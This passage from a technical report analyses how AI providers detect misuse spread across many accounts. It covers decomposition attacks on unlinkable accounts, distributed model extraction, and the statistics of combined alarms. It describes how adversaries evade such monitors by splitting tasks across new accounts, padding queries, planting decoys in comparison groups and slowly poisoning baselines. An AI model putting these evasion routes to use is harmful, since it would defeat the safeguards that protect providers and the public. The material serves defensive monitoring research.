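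## Limits when the service cannot link the accounts

The adapted clustering monitor performed badly in a test of the hardest case for a service, in which each piece of a harmful task arrives from a new account and nothing links the accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues asked whether any monitor could stop such an attack without refusing too many innocent people.

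### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of information, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts could all belong to one person, who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who each need one piece for ordinary work. The wording of the requests, the accounts and the order of arrival are the same in both cases, so the service receives identical data.

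Any rule that uses only those data must therefore make the same decisions in both worlds. If it refuses C after allowing A and B, it stops an attack in the first world but turns away an innocent stranger in the second. Allowing C is harmless in the second world but lets the attack succeed in the first. Random choices don't help, because the rule makes each choice with the same probability in both worlds.

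More computation doesn't help either. The service could draft an answer before deciding, or ask a stronger model, but both methods would start from the same requests and so give the same results in each world. The service can tell the worlds apart only with information from elsewhere, such as proof of who owns the accounts. The argument about quorums is of the same kind, because M truthful witnesses look exactly like M liars.

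Sun and colleagues imagine a defender that cannot link the accounts but has the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which piece each request would provide. Real monitors that use the same data can do no better, so any limit on this defender also applies to those monitors.

### What it costs to stop an attack

The ideal defender can stop every attack by blocking all requests for one necessary piece of each harmful task. But this also blocks matched benign requests, in which people seek the same help for innocent purposes.

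Suppose the service wants to prevent two tasks. The first needs three pieces, for which other people make 10, 4 and 7 matched benign requests. The second needs two pieces, with 6 and 12. To stop both tasks while refusing the fewest benign requests, the service would block the piece with 4 requests and the piece with 6. It would then refuse 10 of the 39 benign requests, or about 26 percent.

If this would block too many benign requests, the service can block at random instead. At the start of each campaign, it could make a random draw with a one in five chance of refusing both of the chosen pieces to everyone. Otherwise, it would allow everything. This policy blocks 2 benign requests on average, and the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time.

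In general, let d be the number of matched benign requests for a task's least requested piece, D the sum of d over all the tasks, and B the average number of matched benign requests that the service blocks in a campaign. The lowest attack success rate that the service can guarantee for every task is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

The formula assumes that the attacker asks for each piece once, that tasks don't share pieces, and that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece. If the service blocks the attacker's request for a piece with probability p, it also blocks an average of c × p of the c benign requests for that piece, because it can't tell them apart from the attacker's. To stop a task with probability r, the blocking probabilities for its pieces must add up to at least r, so the service blocks at least d × r benign requests on average. Across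 all tasks, it blocks at least D × r on average. Setting B equal to D × r gives the formula.

The service should use a single draw for all tasks. With a separate draw for each of the two tasks, it would block the same number of benign requests on average but would stop both tasks only 4 percent of the time. An attacker who needs only one of the tasks would then succeed 96 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

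*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), an earlier study of how people can assemble harmful knowledge from permitted answers, concluded that proper defences inevitably make a model less useful to innocent people. The formula shows that the size of this loss depends on the piece of that knowledge that innocent people request least. If none of them wants one of the pieces, the service can block it without making the model less useful to them.

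### Familiar accounts and new ones

The formula also assumes that the accounts give no hint about which request is the attacker's. This assumption fails if honest users keep coming back while the attacker always uses a new account. The service can then choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for that piece from any unfamiliar account.

Sun and colleagues calculated how many benign requests this rule would block, using 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. In the most favourable case, all the benign requests for a piece come from one recognisable group of users, so the service wrongly blocks that group only once for each task. Blocking those 91 requests (0.8 percent) reduces attack success to zero. In the least favourable case, every benign request comes from a new account, so the service must block every request for the least requested piece of each task, a total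 of 1,998 requests (17.5 percent). If the service may block only 1 percent of benign requests in this case, the attack succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

Most services probably fall between these extremes, because they have regular customers but also gain new ones every day. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of grouping the benign users. With a 1 percent limit on wrongful blocking, the median attack success rate was 80 percent, and nine in ten groupings gave a rate between 36 and 91 percent.

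Even in the most favourable case, a 1 percent limit becomes less effective as attackers make more attempts. Attacks succeed 37 percent of the time with two attempts per piece and 92 percent with sixteen.

A rule of this kind puts every honest newcomer at a disadvantage because attackers can open new accounts. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes the same arrangement in online communities. When new identities are easy to create, people can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a reputation.

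### Testing ten policies

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues began with 491 synthetic programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox. They kept a task if the service refused a request for the whole task, the attacker's own model couldn't do it alone, and the service's answers to separate requests for two to six pieces worked when combined. Of the 262 tasks that passed, 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. Language models wrote the benign requests, and the researchers kept a request only if the service's answer to it passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They then added 1.5 million ordinary requests from public collections.

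A monitor might pass such a test just by recognising the wording of the attacker's requests. To prevent this, the researchers ran 64 rounds on the same traffic, varying which request for each piece counted as the attacker's.

A policy counted as acceptable if it blocked no more than 1 percent of matched benign requests and no more than 0.5 percent of ordinary requests. The thresholds were set on one group of tasks, and the policies were then tested on 21 tasks of similar kinds and 23 of new kinds. The table gives the results when the attacker asks for each piece once.

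| Policy | Similar tasks: attack success | Similar tasks: matched benign requests blocked | New kinds: attack success | New kinds: matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Classifier based on words and letters | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0 | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
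| Model that judges a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Model that compares requests with forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Model that judges a neutral list of earlier requests | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of every piece supplied | 0 | 22.3% | 0 | 25.5% |

The best policy within both limits reduced the attack success rate only to 97.6 percent on similar tasks and 99.0 percent on new ones. Poorly chosen thresholds were only part of the problem. Even when the researchers chose thresholds for the new tasks with hindsight, the lowest attack success rate within the 1 percent limit was 96.3 percent.

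Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a request for one of the pieces above an ordinary request about 97 to 99 percent of the time, but they could barely distinguish the attacker from innocent people who wanted the same piece. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the median ratio between the blocking rates for the attacker and for these innocent people was 1.03.

The last policy in the table shows the difficulty most clearly, because the researchers specified for it exactly which piece each request would provide. With one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of matched benign requests. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests but stopped no attacks, because no account requested more than one piece.

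### Why the clustering monitor did better before

The clustering monitor caught most campaigns when Brown and colleagues tested it, but Sun and colleagues found no setting of their version that blocked attacks and stayed within both limits.

The main reason is probably the difference in harmless traffic. In the earlier test, most of this traffic was unrelated to security, so a cluster of related security work was very likely to be an attack. The later test included about 31 matched benign requests for each piece of an attack, so a cluster around one of the attacker's requests would be mostly harmless. The attack also left less evidence, because each task took only about four requests. Brown and colleagues note that their monitor works when an attack leaves repeated, related fragments.

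The later test also set stricter limits on wrongful blocking. The original monitor's lowest published error rate was 1.47 percent of harmless conversations, nearly three times what the later test allowed for ordinary requests, so its published settings would have failed too.

The adaptation was also weaker than the original. Its judge was a model with 2 billion parameters instead of GPT-4.1 mini, and it read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests began with a background passage longer than that, so the judge almost never reached the part that asked for something. When the researchers deleted the passage, the judge gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. TwinGate, which had outperformed three other defences in earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, had a similar problem. Its maximum input length cut off more than 95 percent of a typical request,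 and after a repair it still blocked nothing within the limits.

The failure of these two adaptations is therefore weak evidence of how well the original systems would perform. The two-worlds argument is much stronger evidence against relying on them, because it doesn't depend on the details of any monitor. But it matters in practice only to the extent that innocent people actually ask for the same pieces.

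### What the test leaves uncertain

No public data show how often that happens, or how many of those people use new accounts. Sun and colleagues chose the numbers in their test, and in practice blocking could affect far fewer benign requests. Real attackers may need a piece that hardly anyone else wants. Harmful tasks may also share pieces, so blocking one piece could stop several tasks. When the researchers let tasks share 80 percent of their pieces, stopping all 91 tasks meant blocking 13.4 percent of matched benign requests, down from 17.5 percent.

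Real attackers may also be easier to recognise, because language models wrote both the attackers' requests and the matched benign ones, which may have made the two sets more alike than real requests would be. All the tasks involved programming, and the 23 new ones came from only 11 families.

Blocking also affects a much smaller percentage of requests when all harmless traffic is counted. In one simulation, matched benign requests made up only 0.061 percent of harmless traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect about 155 in every million harmless requests, which many services would accept. Sun and colleagues prefer to count only matched benign requests, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the percentage without changing which attacks succeed. Their measure also shows how heavily blocking affects people in one line of work. But a service deciding whether to block a dangerous piece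 would reasonably consider both figures. The lower figure also assumes that the monitor perfectly recognizes what each request would provide, which no real monitor does.

### Copying a model through many accounts

Model extraction leaves more evidence than a split task because the attacker needs thousands of answers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider can learn from the queries' text if payment and network details don't link the accounts. In this study, the provider examines one week of traffic at a time and has records of earlier weeks. Each of the attacker's accounts sends about as many queries as an ordinary one, so none stands out by volume.

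The main bound concerns honest groups whose queries follow the same pattern as the campaign's. These might be students with the same homework or a company testing a model. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of harmless weeks. A test that detects the campaign with probability q will also flag the honest group with probability q, which causes a false alarm in at least π × q of harmless weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

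probability of detection ≤ α/π.

If an honest group that matches the campaign appears in one week out of five, no test with a false-alarm limit of 1 percent can detect the campaign more than 5 percent of the time. If such a group appears every week, the maximum detection rate falls to 1 percent.

A campaign that differs even slightly from every honest group is easier to catch, because the evidence builds up over the weeks. This limits what an attacker can take unnoticed. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that concern the skill the attacker wants to copy. Over n queries, an attacker can add only about

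√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful queries to the usual number before an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch would notice. Khilar's example has 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, of which 1.48 percent would normally be useful. The attacker can send about 51 useful queries beyond the usual 291. Sending four times as many queries would only double the extra number.

Khilar tested several detectors on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each IP address as an account. The most robust detector compared each account's topics with the previous month's traffic and looked for accounts that differed from that traffic in the same direction. Khilar added 50 campaign accounts to each week and evaluated the detectors on 17 weeks not used to design them. To estimate what the attacker would gain, Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each kind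 of campaign and gave it a school mathematics test.

| Campaign | Weeks in which the most robust detector caught it | Improvement in the small model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a public mathematics dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half dataset problems, half real users' prompts | 50–57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' prompts, with extra mathematics | 4% | 2.2 points |

False alarms occurred in about 2 percent of cases. In the earlier weeks that Khilar used for development, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. The most successful campaign that evaded every detector improved the small model's score by 4.4 points, or 42 percent of the gain from the easily detected campaign. Avoiding detection therefore reduced the attacker's gain, but this finding comes from one small model and one test, and some of the differences amount to only a few correct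 answers.

The detector responds to a shared, unusual topic, whatever the reason for it. When Khilar simulated an honest group running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the detector flagged the group every time. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the detector's threshold, the detection rate fell from 98 to 32 percent, for much the same reason that 50 slightly raised accounts could shift the baseline for the thousand accounts.

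The greatest obstacle to using such a detector is that a campaign may make up a tiny share of the accounts on a large service. The campaign made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in these tests, but 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05 percent. At shares of 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

Resellers may be even harder to detect. An account that relays real customers' requests has an unlimited supply of ordinary-looking prompts, and if its traffic follows the same pattern as direct customers' traffic, the bound applies in full. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unclear how closely real relays match that pattern.

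Combining content with timing makes it harder for the attacker to avoid detection. In the later study of request timing, Khilar considered a monitor whose evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries it has sent. If one query gives evidence ε and the alarm threshold is z, a campaign of n queries needs at least nε²/z² accounts to stay below the threshold. With a million queries, ε = 0.1 and z = 4, that is 625 accounts. If the attacker's software has only eight workers sending requests, the workers must switch accounts at least 617 times in total, and each switch leaves a weak trace in the timing.

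### Ways around the limits

All these limits concern what a service can infer from requests. A service can get around them by obtaining other information, by making new accounts scarce, or by restricting what people can do with the answers.

Reliable linkage would help most. In the test by Sun and colleagues, a defender who knew which answers the attacker would combine stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests. Even partial linkage helps against extraction. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's content method found 96 to 100 percent of them, but only when the campaign's size was known and the threshold was chosen with hindsight. A provider can also gather evidence by slowing a suspected group at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged an honest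 team with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time.

Making accounts expensive to create works better against large campaigns than against small ones. If an account costs $20, a task split into four pieces, one per account, costs an attacker only $80. The cost may also be lower than the service expects because an attacker can often use one paid resource for several accounts, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization*. If the $20 pays for a phone number that can verify five accounts, the 43 accounts that trip the capped alarm half the time require nine numbers and cost $180, not $860. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that counting the full price for every account overstated an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A service can prevent this reuse by limiting how many accounts may share a number, which costs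 nothing extra for a person with one account.

Another option is to limit how many identities each person can have. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a government, which already knows who its citizens are, issue each person a fixed number of anonymous tokens per website and period. The website would learn nothing about the person, but it also couldn't tell whether four tokens came from one person or four. A limit of ten tokens would therefore do little to stop one person from splitting a task across four accounts, but it would seriously hinder a campaign that needs thousands of accounts.

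A service can restrict what people do with its answers without knowing who they are. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting which tools a customer may use or running code only in a sandbox. For example, a service could run a program itself and return only the result, so that an attacker could not combine the program with others. Honest customers who need the program wouldn't get it either.

To counter extraction, a service can make the answers it gives different accounts less useful in combination. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) does this by controlling the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. In the simplest version, the first request from every account uses the same random numbers, the second request uses another shared set, and so on. Each account still receives varied answers of normal quality. But when all requests are alike, an attacker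 who sends 100 requests from each of 100 accounts gets 100 different answers instead of 10,000. The guaranteed limit on the copied model's error is then about ten times as high.

The full version bases the random numbers on the topic of a request and how often the account has asked about it. In experiments with images, mathematics and programming, models trained on the pooled answers performed worse. The method does not protect against a split task, because the attacker needs only one good answer for each piece.

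## Combining several rules in one misuse detector

The largest-score, quorum and capped-sum alarms each missed some ways of splitting the campaign's total of 200 among accounts. A service can catch all of these splits by running the three alarms side by side and responding when any of them fires.

### Dividing the false-alarm budget

With three alarms and unchanged thresholds, a false alarm would occur about every 19 years instead of every 86. To return to roughly the old rate, the service can divide the permitted false-alarm probability equally among the three rules, allowing each about one false alarm in 95,000 days. The probability that at least one alarm fires is never more than the sum of the three probabilities, even if the alarms tend to fire on the same days.

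The thresholds rise only a little, because high scores on a bell curve quickly become rarer as they increase. The capped sum's threshold rises from 4 to 4.25 standard deviations, which is a total of 134.4. The threshold for the largest score rises from 5.4 to 5.6, and the quorum rises from 8 to 9 accounts scoring above 3. With these thresholds, the three rules together cause a false alarm at most about once in 83 years.

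| Accounts sharing a total of 200 | Largest score above 5.6: alarms per 100 days | Nine accounts above 3: alarms per 100 days | Capped sum above 134.4: alarms per 100 days | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 99 | 97 | More than 99 |
| 400 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 98 | 98 |

This campaign is strong enough that the higher thresholds hardly matter. Their drawback is easier to see in the total evidence an adversary can produce before the alarm fires on half of all days.

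| Accounts used | Best single rule, old threshold | All three rules, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 53 |
| 100 | 128 | 132 |
| 400 | 127 | 135 |

The adversary can hide 3 to 6 percent more misuse from the combined detector than from the best single rule, but a service could choose that rule only if it knew the coalition's size in advance.

Combining rules sometimes detects more than any single rule. When the operator's 100 accounts each score 1.5 higher, the capped sum fires on 66 days in 100 at the new threshold, down from 74. The quorum fires on 39, often on different days, so at least one of the two rules fires on about 77.

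Statisticians have studied the two-rule case. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows that a test combining a sum and a maximum works both when a change affects few components and when it affects many of them weakly. According to *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024), giving each test half the false-alarm budget detects at least as much as the better test alone would with that half. If the tests are nearly independent and have detection rates a and b, the combined rate is about a + b − ab.

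The monitor built by Brown and colleagues instead requires a cluster to pass both a sum and a quorum before a language model reads it, unless the new request is suspicious enough by itself. This avoids some expensive reviews, but the cluster tests miss anything that either rule alone would miss. If the thousand accounts had to trip both the quorum and the capped sum at the thresholds above, the service would catch only the campaign with 100 accounts.

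Adding more rules can also make a detector miss more misuse. One of Khilar's detectors examined up to 20 candidate groups a week and kept the highest score, so its threshold had to be high enough to allow for the highest of up to 20 chance scores. For campaigns padded with ordinary prompts, its detection rate fell from about 40 percent during development to zero on later data. A detector that examined only the leading group still caught 50 to 57 percent. Khilar recommends running the broader search alongside the narrower one rather than in place of it.

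A false-alarm budget also needs a time span, because a detector that averages one false alarm in 83 years still has an 11 percent chance of raising at least one within ten years. In *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series*, Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues (2020) distinguish monitors that control the average time to a false alarm from monitors that control the probability of ever raising one. They consider the second kind more reasonable when a false alarm has serious consequences. The clipped test by Saha and Ramdas controls this probability. A service that accepted a 1 percent risk of ever raising a false alarm could run three such tests and sound the alarm when any of them reached 300, instead of the 100 it would use for a single test.

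### Keeping what the cap removes

The combined detector again lets a single account set off an alarm, which capping had prevented. Any account that scores above 5.6 triggers the largest-score alarm, whether the cause is misuse, a bug or a prank. The fix is to have that alarm start a review of that account and nothing else. An account that scores 200 then adds 3 to the service's total, and its reviewer sees the full 200.

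Because such a review affects only one account, its threshold can be lower. Li recommends choosing it by the expected number of wrongful flags, which is easy to add up over time. Allowing one wrongful review a week among the thousand accounts gives a threshold of about 3.6. While the operator with 100 accounts is active, an average of between one and two of those accounts would exceed it each day.

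Li also explains why limiting the share of false flags at each moment is a poor substitute. If a service has no misuse and a 1 percent chance of a false flag each day, it has a 97 percent chance of at least one flag in a year, and every flag that year is false.

Groups of linked accounts need the same treatment. If the service has linked the 30 flagrant accounts, each account's full score goes to its own review. The group's total after the account cap, 90, goes to the group's own alarm. The group cap then reduces that to about 16, and only this amount goes into the total for the whole service.

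The account cap should come first. A group of 100 accounts may add up to 30 to the service's total, and without an account cap, one faulty account could use up the whole allowance. This ordering follows from arithmetic, not from a published trial. Large services already act at both levels. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, one user can then lose access for suspicious activity, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

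But the customer supplies those identifiers, so a dishonest customer could invent a new one for every request. A service should therefore also keep a total for the organisation.

The detector should also count distinct sources separately from suspicious requests. If 600 suspicious requests come from one account, the cause may be a program stuck in a loop, which a message to the customer may resolve. When the same number comes from 600 accounts, no account stands out, and the service has to look for a campaign or a cause that affects everyone. The Moonshot relay, with about six requests a day from each of 5,380 accounts, would hardly show up in any count of requests per account. A third count, of groups of linked accounts, would show whether the 600 accounts are independent sources.

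### From logging to blocking

A service can log the evidence about an account, review the account, slow it down or block it. How much evidence it needs for each response depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose that slowing down a misuser prevents 20 times as much harm as slowing down an innocent person causes, while for blocking the ratio is only 2. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the odds of misuse exceed 1 to 20, and blocking when they exceed 1 to 2. If one account in 1,000 is engaged in misuse, the initial odds are 1 to 999. With the log-likelihood ratio capped at 1.58, each day of high scores multiplies the odds by at most 4.9. At that maximum, two days aren't enough for either response, three are enough to justify slowing the account down, and four are enough to justify blocking it.

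The harm ratios are invented, but the calculation shows why no single score, however extreme, should block anyone. The calculation assumes that each day's score is new evidence. A stuck program would produce the same high score every day and get its owner blocked on the fourth day, so someone should look at what the account is doing before the service blocks it.

AI companies describe a similar progression in their published practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that examines the flagged ones. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may receive deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Possible consequences range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to loss of the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, and finally suspension or a ban.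 OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts a coarse tool, because much of the work can serve either defence or attack.

One mild response to suspected misuse is to slow an account's requests. When an account has recently sent many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all its requests, including those on unrelated subjects. New risky activity can extend this period. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another mild response, in which a less capable model answers when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5.

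In severe cases, the response can extend beyond the account that set off the alarm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that a ban may include the user's other accounts, and that people can appeal. The evidence linking the accounts needs to be about as strong as the evidence of misuse, since a mistaken link would get an uninvolved person banned.

Mild first responses also reduce what an adversary can gain by causing false alarms. If an alarm only starts a review, a false one wastes the reviewers' time but doesn't shut anyone out.

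Automated reviewers add errors too. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity. They seemed to react strongly to odd names and high volumes of activity. If high volume also set off the first alarm, the reviewer repeats the mistake. A reviewer that sees the content of the requests, but not the score or the volume, should give a more independent opinion, although this too is an untested inference.

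### When all accounts move together

Caps limit the effect of a few accounts that move a lot, but not of many accounts that move a little together. If every pair of accounts has a correlation of 0.01, all the scores rise or fall together by about 0.1 on a typical day. A cap at 3 barely affects a shift that small, but across 1,000 accounts the shift raises or lowers the total by about 100.

The variance of the total is n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. For the thousand accounts, this is 1,000 × 10.99, so the standard deviation is about 105 instead of 32. The original threshold then gives a false alarm on 11 percent of quiet days instead of 0.003 percent, and the combined detector's slightly higher threshold only reduces this to 10 percent.

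The correlation affects the other two rules much less. The quorum's false alarms become about ten times as frequent, but still occur only once in 23 years. The largest-score rule raises no more false alarms than before, because the correlation doesn't change how often any one account exceeds 5.6. Only the capped sum therefore needs correcting. Raising its threshold to 4.25 of the new standard deviations, about 446, would restore its false-alarm rate, but it would then catch the operator with 100 accounts on fewer than one day in 400.

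Correlation also undermines the theory behind combined tests. *On testing mean of high dimensional compositional data* (2024) points out that the sum and the maximum are nearly independent only if the components are more weakly correlated than either test alone requires. Dividing the false-alarm budget among the rules doesn't require that independence, but each rule's false-alarm rate must be correct.

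In real traffic, ordinary users' behavior changes together. When Khilar set alarm thresholds using early weeks of chatbot traffic, 12 percent of later harmless weeks triggered false alarms, instead of the intended 1 percent. Resampling individual accounts to simulate harmless traffic also failed, because it removed these shared changes. Khilar got much closer to the intended rate by comparing each week with the four before it and setting thresholds from whole past weeks. In the main test on later data, false-alarm rates were between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the intended rate.

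A service can shift its own total of flagged requests by changing its safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its biology classifier, which in its tests reduced the number of biology requests diverted to the less capable model by about 85 percent. OpenAI reported a change in the other direction. Its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Neither company describes an aggregate alarm that failed as a result. But if a service's daily flags fell from 1,000 to 150 overnight, a campaign that added 300 would bring the total to only 450, less than half the old baseline.

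For changes like these, the service can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations and rescale the new scores so that harmless accounts again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For news events, it needs a comparison group.

The service has to subtract from each score the average of other accounts that respond to the same events. If it subtracted the average of all 1,000 accounts being scored, the results would always add up to zero, with or without misuse. With 1,000 comparison accounts, the standard deviation of the difference is about 44, because the comparison adds its own noise, and the capped sum catches the operator with 100 accounts on about 17 days in 100. With 9,000 comparison accounts, the standard deviation falls to 33 and the capped sum catches the operator on about 57 days in 100, compared with 66 if there were no shared movement.

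A detector can also rely less on sums. Gösmann and colleagues monitor each stream separately, use the largest result, and set the threshold from an initial period without changes. Their method allows for correlation between streams and over time. Like any rule that uses the largest score, it is weak against coalitions that spread their evidence thinly.

### Hiding in what the service subtracts

An adversary can exploit any comparison by influencing both sides of it. If the operator also runs 100 accounts in a comparison group of 1,000 and raises their scores by 1.5, the difference between the groups returns to zero on average. These decoys only have to look slightly suspicious, which they can do without causing harm. An alarm on the comparison group would be unlikely to detect them, because they raise its average by 0.15 and ordinary events move it by 0.1 on a typical day.

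Larger comparison groups are harder to influence. With 9,000 accounts, the operator would need 900 decoys. The service could also choose accounts that are hard for an adversary to obtain, such as those of long-standing customers who have verified their identity. However, those customers may react to events differently from new ones. The start of a university term, for instance, could raise the scores of thousands of new student accounts but hardly affect those of established businesses.

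An adversary can also use timing to hide a campaign. If the service raises its thresholds during major news events, the adversary can wait for one. If the service sets a new baseline from current traffic after each classifier update, the baseline will include any campaign already under way. The service can avoid this second problem by running the new classifier on stored traffic from a trusted earlier period, if its privacy rules allow it to keep that traffic.

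The most patient adversary raises activity slowly while the service is still establishing a baseline of normal activity. In Khilar's tests, this reduced one detector's detection rate from 89 percent to zero and another's from 80 to 2 percent. This happened because a threshold meant to raise an alarm in 1 percent of harmless periods is set at the score that only 1 percent of past periods exceeded. Once the campaign is present in more than 1 percent of those periods, its own scores determine the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference data beside the current ones and checking how far the thresholds have drifted.

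### Testing the detector

A good test adds known faults and campaigns to real traffic and checks each alarm separately. The table gives the expected results for the thousand accounts if the bell-curve model holds. Service-wide alarms are those from the capped sum or the quorum.

| Added to an ordinary day | Largest-score alarms per 100 days | Service-wide alarms per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One account at 200 | 100 | Fewer than 1 |
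| Eight hostile accounts just above 3 | Fewer than 1 | 74 |
| An operator with 100 accounts raised by 1.5 | Fewer than 1 | 77 |
| The same operator and one account at −200 | Fewer than 1 | 75 |
| An honest company with 100 accounts raised by 1.5 | Fewer than 1 | 77 |
| Every account raised by 0.1 | Fewer than 1 | 14 |

A single faulty account does little damage, but eight hostile accounts are enough to trigger a quorum alarm on most days. The first response to a quorum alarm should therefore be to examine the accounts that triggered it, not to restrict the whole service.

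The detector uses only scores, so the honest company sets off the alarm as often as the operator. A test without matched benign requests would not reveal this problem. Khilar simulated an honest group running a mathematics test from only three accounts. The most robust detector flagged the group in 34 percent of weeks, and two others flagged it in about 90 percent.

Khilar also ran each test twice on the same traffic, once with the campaign and once without. A detection counted only if the alarm fired with the campaign and did not fire without it. This prevents a detector that fires all the time from looking successful. The thresholds should be fixed before the last test, which should use later traffic that was not used to choose them.

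When estimating a false-alarm rate, the number of independent periods matters more than the number of tests. Khilar found no false alarms in 960 test windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and accounts within a week share the same events. So the result shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 12 percent, not below the 0.3 percent that 960 independent windows would suggest. By the same reasoning, directly confirming a rate of one in 30,000 days would take about 250 years of quiet traffic.

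A service can check the model at a lower threshold instead. If the accounts are independent, their total should exceed two standard deviations, about 63, on roughly 8 days a year. With a correlation of 0.01, that would rise to about 100 days. A year of past data is easily enough to tell the two cases apart, but not to prove that the model still holds at four standard deviations.

The results should include the number of people wrongly flagged each day and how long the consequences last, as well as rates. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, and its appeal instructions refer to a seven-day restriction. If a service with ten million accounts wrongly restricted just one in 10,000 each day, for seven days each, about 7,000 innocent users would be without access at any time.
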